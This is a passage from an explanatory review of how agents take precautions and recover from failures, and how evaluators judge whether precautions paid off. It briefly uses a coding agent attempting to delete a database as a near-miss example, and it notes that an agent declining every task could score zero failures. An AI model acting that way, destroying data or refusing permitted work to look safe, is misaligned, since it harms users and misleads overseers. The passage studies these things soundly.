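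One kind of monitor checked every five seconds whether the robot had covered a set share of the distance it could have covered at top speed. Nine versions used shares from 10% to 90%. The other kind required the robot to get 26 or 11 metres from its last milestone within 30 seconds, with the distance depending on the course. One version reset the milestone as soon as the robot had gone far enough, while the other always waited for the 30 seconds to pass.

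The robot used one planner to find a route and another to follow it. When a monitor detected a problem, the software shut down both planners, backed the robot up for two seconds, and launched a pair of planners again. Depending on the policy, this was the next of five pairs, the other of two alternating pairs, or the same pair as before. Molnar ran each policy 30 times on each of two courses, one among buildings and one that led into a forest, and measured how far from the goal the robot finished.

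Switching planners often made things worse. One policy started with the combination that, used alone, had completed the most of the two courses. Under that policy, 5 of the 11 monitors among the buildings and 7 of the 11 in the forest left the robot significantly farther from the goal than keeping that combination throughout. Molnar reports no monitor that left it significantly closer.

Whether switching helped depended on which combination the robot started with. When it began among the buildings with a combination that had never completed that course, and could switch to the best one, all nine progress monitors did better than the weak combination alone. When it began with the best one and could switch to the weak one, 10 of the 11 monitors made the result worse. As with revising a plan that is probably correct, the agent should switch only if the alternative is likely to do better. A robot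 making slow progress may just be taking a necessary detour.

For the policy that began with the best combination, Molnar recommends the monitor that required 20% of top-speed progress, because it was the only one that did no significant harm in any comparison. That may have been luck, since the monitors set at 10% and 30% both did harm in the forest. The evidence is stronger that a policy ordered by speed benefited from monitors that rarely intervened. In the forest, both fixed-distance monitors brought the robot closer to the goal than its starting combination did alone.

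An earlier study by Molnar, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported that switching planners when the current one couldn't find a route led to fewer failures and shorter missions. Gopal (2023), in *Learning Metareasoning Policies for Motion Planning*, trained a classifier to choose among eight planner combinations, which also improved the success rate. Choosing a planner that suits the situation seems to matter more than reacting quickly when the current one performs poorly.

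### Restarting, resuming and rolling back

Software agents can return to an earlier point more easily than robots, so they have to decide how much work to repeat. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted an AI agent with one temporary failure, such as a tool error, early in a task or about 70% of the way through. The agent could restart the task, resume from the failed step with an error notice, or roll back to the beginning of the user's latest request. The team divided the energy used in all runs, including failed ones, by the number of correct results.

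Let S be the energy already used when the failure happens and E the energy of a complete run. Restarting brings the total to S + E. Resuming brings it to E + Δ, where Δ is any extra energy that the resumed run needs. If the two succeed with probabilities p_R and p_K, restarting uses less energy per correct result when

(S + E)/p_R < (E + Δ)/p_K.

After early failures, restarting succeeded in 112 of 120 runs and resuming in 91, and restarting used 22% less energy per correct result. After late failures, resuming used 24% less. At the success rates for early failures, restarting would use less energy per correct result if the failure came in the first 23% of the task, measured by energy, even if resuming needed no extra energy, which it did. Resuming may succeed less often because the failed call stays in the conversation. Panigrahy and colleagues cite experiments in which this made small models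 more likely to repeat the call.

The results for late tool errors, with 30 runs of each kind, were:

| Response | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Roll back | 27 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |
| Resume | 24 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |

Measuring energy per correct result counts a failed run only as wasted energy. If each wrong result also carries a separate penalty, resuming is best when that penalty is below 870 joules, rolling back is best from there up to about 12,500 joules, and restarting is best above that. These limits are rough because restarting and rolling back differed by only one run in 30.

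Rolling back is probably the best choice for a developer who wants to use the same response to every failure. Across all the failures tested on the main model, it used an average of 6.5% more energy per correct result than the best response for each case, compared with 15.2% more for resuming and 18.7% more for restarting. The agent solved these tasks reliably when nothing interrupted it, so the figures may not apply to harder tasks. *AgentRewind* (2026) combines rollback with a memory of previous attempts, so the agent can return to an earlier state without forgetting what went wrong.

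Rolling back requires preparation, because the agent has to save its state beforehand. Panigrahy and colleagues refer to classical models, by Young and Daly, of how often to do this. In the simplest version, saving takes C minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the agent saves every t minutes. A failure then destroys t/2 minutes of work on average, so the share of time lost is about

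C/t + t/(2M),

which is lowest when t = √(2CM). If saving takes one minute and failures come every 200 minutes, the agent should save every 20 minutes. It then loses 5% of its time to saving and 5% to repeating work. Saving every 5 minutes, or every 80, would raise the total loss from 10% to 21%.

Checking each step can make rollback cheaper. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for a task of n steps that an agent does in segments of k steps, repeating any segment that fails a check at the end. If each accepted step costs g and is wrong with probability q, and the segment check costs v and never errs, the expected total is

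(n/k)(kg + v)/(1 − q)^k.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step has a cost g of 1 and a probability q of 10% of being wrong, and v is 4. Segments of four or five steps are best, and the total cost is 305. If checking every step raises g to 1.5 but lowers q to 2%, segments of ten steps are best, and the total cost falls to 233. If the agent checked every step but saved no states, it would have to repeat the whole task after any error, and the total cost would be about 1,160.

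More recovery isn't always better. When the developers of the agent in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* removed its limit on recovery attempts, the agent succeeded slightly more often but used much more time and computation. Comparing recovery methods by the resources they use can also mislead. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) subtracts a small penalty for each method's resource use, and shows that the methods using the fewest resources then rank highest both when every method works and when none does. A developer should therefore check that a method works at all before choosing it for its low resource use.

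Restoring a saved state doesn't undo an email or payment that has already been sent. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that retries failed calls, reverses their effects where possible, and avoids carrying out the same action twice. When 30% of calls failed, the system completed 57% of 30 shopping-service tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Replaying from a saved state did about as well, at 53%, but none of the six other methods exceeded 7%. The system's advantage was greatest when an action had taken effect but the agent never received confirmation, because a simple retry would then repeat the action.

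*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that restoring an agent can revive a permission that should have expired. It finds that researchers often describe rollback methods but almost never measure how well they work. Designers therefore have little basis for assuming that f is low. When an agent can't undo an action, f is close to 1, so the break-even probability is low and most of the effort should come before the action.

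## Judging whether the extra actions were worth it

When an agent takes a precaution and nothing goes wrong, either the precaution prevented a failure or none would have happened anyway. The two cases look the same afterwards. Loeb (2014), in *Economic Aspects of Cybersecurity*, says the benefits of security spending cannot be measured precisely, because a firm would need to know what it would have lost without the spending.

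Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 similar tasks and could somehow see how each would end both with and without an extra action:

| Without the action | With the action | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | No failure | 940 |
| Failure | No failure | 40 |
| Failure | Failure | 10 |
| No failure | Failure | 10 |

The action reduces failures from 50 to 20 per 1,000 tasks: it prevents 40 and causes 10. If a failure costs 100 and the action costs 1 per task, it saves 3,000 for an outlay of 1,000. But a company that always takes the action sees only 980 tasks without a failure and 20 with one. The chance that the action prevented a failure in any one of the 980 is about 4% (40/980), and the chance that it caused any one of the 20 failures is 50%.

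Luck would be a problem even if the company could see both columns. The van driver crossing the mountain pass can nearly see both, because the driver knows afterwards whether it snowed. With a 15% chance of snow, fitting chains before leaving is better than going without, but on the 85% of trips without snow, the 20 minutes spent fitting them are wasted. The driver would need about 200 trips before the average net saving from fitting chains was twice its standard error. A driver who leaves the chains off when the chance of snow is 5% has also decided well, but will get stuck on one trip in 20.

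### Recovering the missing comparison

In a simulation, an evaluator can replay the same situation with and without the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* also uses replay to find which facts an action depends on. It starts from a state in which everything the action relies on is true, makes one fact false, and runs the action again to see whether the result changes. If neither of two facts matters alone, it makes both false together, which reveals cases where either fact is enough.

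Replay can show which row of the table a task belongs in. Other methods compare only totals, and totals of 50 and 20 failures would also fit an action that prevented 30 failures and caused none. But replay depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and the simulators in this study left out delayed effects and damage to reputation. It can also be unclear what counts as the same situation. In NBeacons, getting the grappling hook takes two actions, so a gust that would have followed the agent's first move now comes while the agent is still getting the hook. The designer has to decide whether the gust should come at the same time in both runs or after the same move.

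Outside a simulation, an evaluator can toss a coin to decide which tasks get the extra action. Over enough tasks, the two groups should differ only in the action, so the difference in their failure rates estimates its effect. This assumes that one task doesn't affect another. If a lock only sends a thief next door, the houses without locks will be burgled more often than if nobody had a lock, and the experiment will exaggerate the benefit.

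Random trials also need many failures. Suppose one task in 100 fails, each failure wastes 200 minutes, and a minute of extra thinking might halve the failure rate. By the earlier calculation, detecting that effect takes about 4,700 tasks with the extra thinking and 4,700 without. If the thinking does halve the rate, it saves as much time as it takes, so the experiment loses no time on average, but if it does nothing, the experiment wastes 4,700 minutes, or 78 hours. Randomising loses the least time when a precaution seems to save about as much time as it takes. It would be reckless to withhold a precaution from half the tasks if it probably prevents disasters.

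Sometimes the amount of prevention varies without anyone planning an experiment. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared changes in disaster damage within US counties after higher and lower federal spending on preparedness, adjusting for nationwide changes. A 1% increase in spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Counting later cycles too, and allowing for interest and wear, they estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27.

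Officials don't choose at random where to spend, which can distort such a comparison. Counties tend to get more preparedness money after a disaster, and the following years would probably have been quieter anyway. The estimated effect fell by about a fifth when Healy and Malhotra controlled for earlier damage and relief spending. They also caution that the next project may save less than the average one, because officials may already have funded the most urgent ones. *Public Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (Petkov, 2021) instead matches 904 coastal counties by economic development, population and weather risk. Matching works if the counties don't differ in some other way that affects damage.

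An agent that records its estimates can also compare them with results across many decisions. If it predicted 20 failures in 1,000 tasks and 40 happened, its estimates were almost certainly too low, since independent failures would rarely exceed 29 by chance. Agreement between estimates and results is harder to interpret. If the agent predicted 50 failures without its precautions and 20 with them, and 20 happened, the precautions may have prevented 30 failures, or the agent may have overestimated the danger and taken precautions that did nothing. Tasks where it skipped the precautions don't settle this, because it skipped them where it expected less danger. Choosing at random whether to take the precautions in a small share of close cases would help.

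### Scoring the decision instead of the outcome

Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer avoid needing the missing comparison by scoring only the potential payoff of preparing. For a single decision, this agrees with a long tradition in decision analysis. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who described a decision as a bet to be judged by its stakes and odds.

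Because the agent supplies the stakes and odds itself, errors in its model can inflate its score. If the model includes gusts that never happen in reality, the agent would get an excellent score for packing a hook, and its score would stay high no matter how many journeys were calm.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* uses a more careful score that has the same problem. It compares its gate with an exact planner that has the same beliefs and doesn't know which memories are out of date. This is fairer than a comparison with someone who knows the truth, because before its first check an agent may have identical information about a sound memory and a stale one, and so has to treat them alike. But if the shared probabilities are wrong, the gate and the planner can agree perfectly and both decide badly.

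Baron and Hershey argue that if a judge already knows everything the decision maker knew, the outcome adds nothing about the quality of that decision. The outcome can still improve estimates for similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives some idea of how many are red. An evaluator can therefore score each decision on the information available at the time, and use outcomes from many decisions to test the estimates. An agent that keeps predicting gusts but meeting calm air would then have to lower its estimates of their probability, and its later scores would fall.

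### How people judge prevention

People often let the outcome of a decision affect their view of its quality, which psychologists call outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8% chance of killing him. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the average gap was 0.70. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

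Another of their experiments is closer to judging a precaution, because the 40 participants learned what would have happened otherwise. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. They therefore showed outcome bias even when they knew how the alternative would have turned out, judging the same cautious choice to be wiser when the gamble would have failed.

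*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap may have been smaller in the original because some students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no comparison group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who said it shouldn't still gave higher ratings after a success.

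Outcome bias may affect effort as well as judgement. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggests that people apply outcome bias in advance. Raising a chance of success from 10% to 20% prevents as many failures as raising it from 80% to 90%. But an effort that raises the chance to only 20% will usually be followed by failure, so it may seem wasted.

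Near misses cause a related mistake. A near miss is an event that could have ended in failure but didn't, partly by luck, so it is usually a sign of danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers treat near misses as successes and feel safer after them. In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur go on to underestimate danger and take more risks (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

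AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for safety professionals, says that precautions look to most people like snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away. Someone who has never had a serious accident concludes that the precautions are pointless. To learn from a near miss, an evaluator should find out what stopped the failure. If a coding agent tries to delete a database and fails, the danger is real whatever stopped it. If the agent lacked permission, a safeguard worked, but if the network connection happened to drop, there may be no safeguard.

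Healy and Malhotra also studied how voters respond to prevention, using results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 for almost every county. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

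The study's results give more support to the idea that voters reward money paid to them personally than to the idea that voters can see a relief payment but can't see the damage that preparedness prevented. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no votes, though its benefits are visible.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want disaster prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real referendums, voters approved nine of 11 disaster preparedness measures (82%),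 compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

Respondents gave up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor, and 11 referendums are too few to show much. But these findings are compatible with the election results, because the researchers told respondents about the spending, while real voters may never hear of it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, based on another national survey, also reports equal public interest in preparedness and relief. Officials who want credit for prevention may therefore do better to publicise it than to assume that voters don't care.

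### What to report

An evaluator should report at least the numbers of failures, extra actions, declined tasks and completed tasks together, because an agent that declines everything has no failures and makes no checks. In the ToolSandbox tests, the memory gate approved no harmful actions at any of its stricter settings, but the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead ranged from 0% to 46.5%. In AppWorld, checking everything gave the lowest share of runs with a harmful action, 8.5%, but only 11% of tasks were completed, far fewer than with the adaptive gate.

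The same researchers also compared policies on 2,000 simulated cases that they designed to need more complicated checking. In the table, "neither" means that the agent did no harm but didn't complete the task safely, presumably because it declined. The combined loss adds the losses from the agent's decisions to a weighted cost of checking, so lower is better:

| Policy | Harmful | Cost of checks | Completed safely | Neither | Combined loss |
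|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 14.2% | 0 | 85.8% | 0% | 0.682 |
| Always check everything | 0.55% | 14.25 | 84.05% | 15.4% | 0.890 |
| Static policy | 1.1% | 3.75 | 77.35% | 21.55% | 0.455 |
| Adaptive gate, looking one check ahead | 1.2% | 4.01 | 81.5% | 17.3% | 0.424 |
| Exact planner | 1.7% | 2.55 | 81.4% | 16.9% | 0.381 |

The exact planner has the lowest combined loss but isn't the best on any single measure. Checking everything causes the least harm but has the highest combined loss. Never checking is the best policy on cost, completed tasks and declined tasks. The first row also provides the missing comparison by showing what happens on the same kind of case without any checks.

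The combined loss depends on how the evaluator weighs harm against effort, so it shouldn't replace the separate figures. Per 1,000 cases, the adaptive gate approves five fewer harmful actions than the exact planner but spends 1,460 more units on checks, and the two complete almost the same number of tasks. Someone willing to spend more than about 292 units to prevent one harmful approval should prefer the adaptive gate.

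Evaluators also need to state what each percentage is a share of. In AppWorld, the adaptive gate's harmful approvals were 7.9% of all the proposals it judged, but 15.8% of the unsafe ones. The first figure would fall if more of the proposals were safe, even if the gate got no better at stopping unsafe ones.
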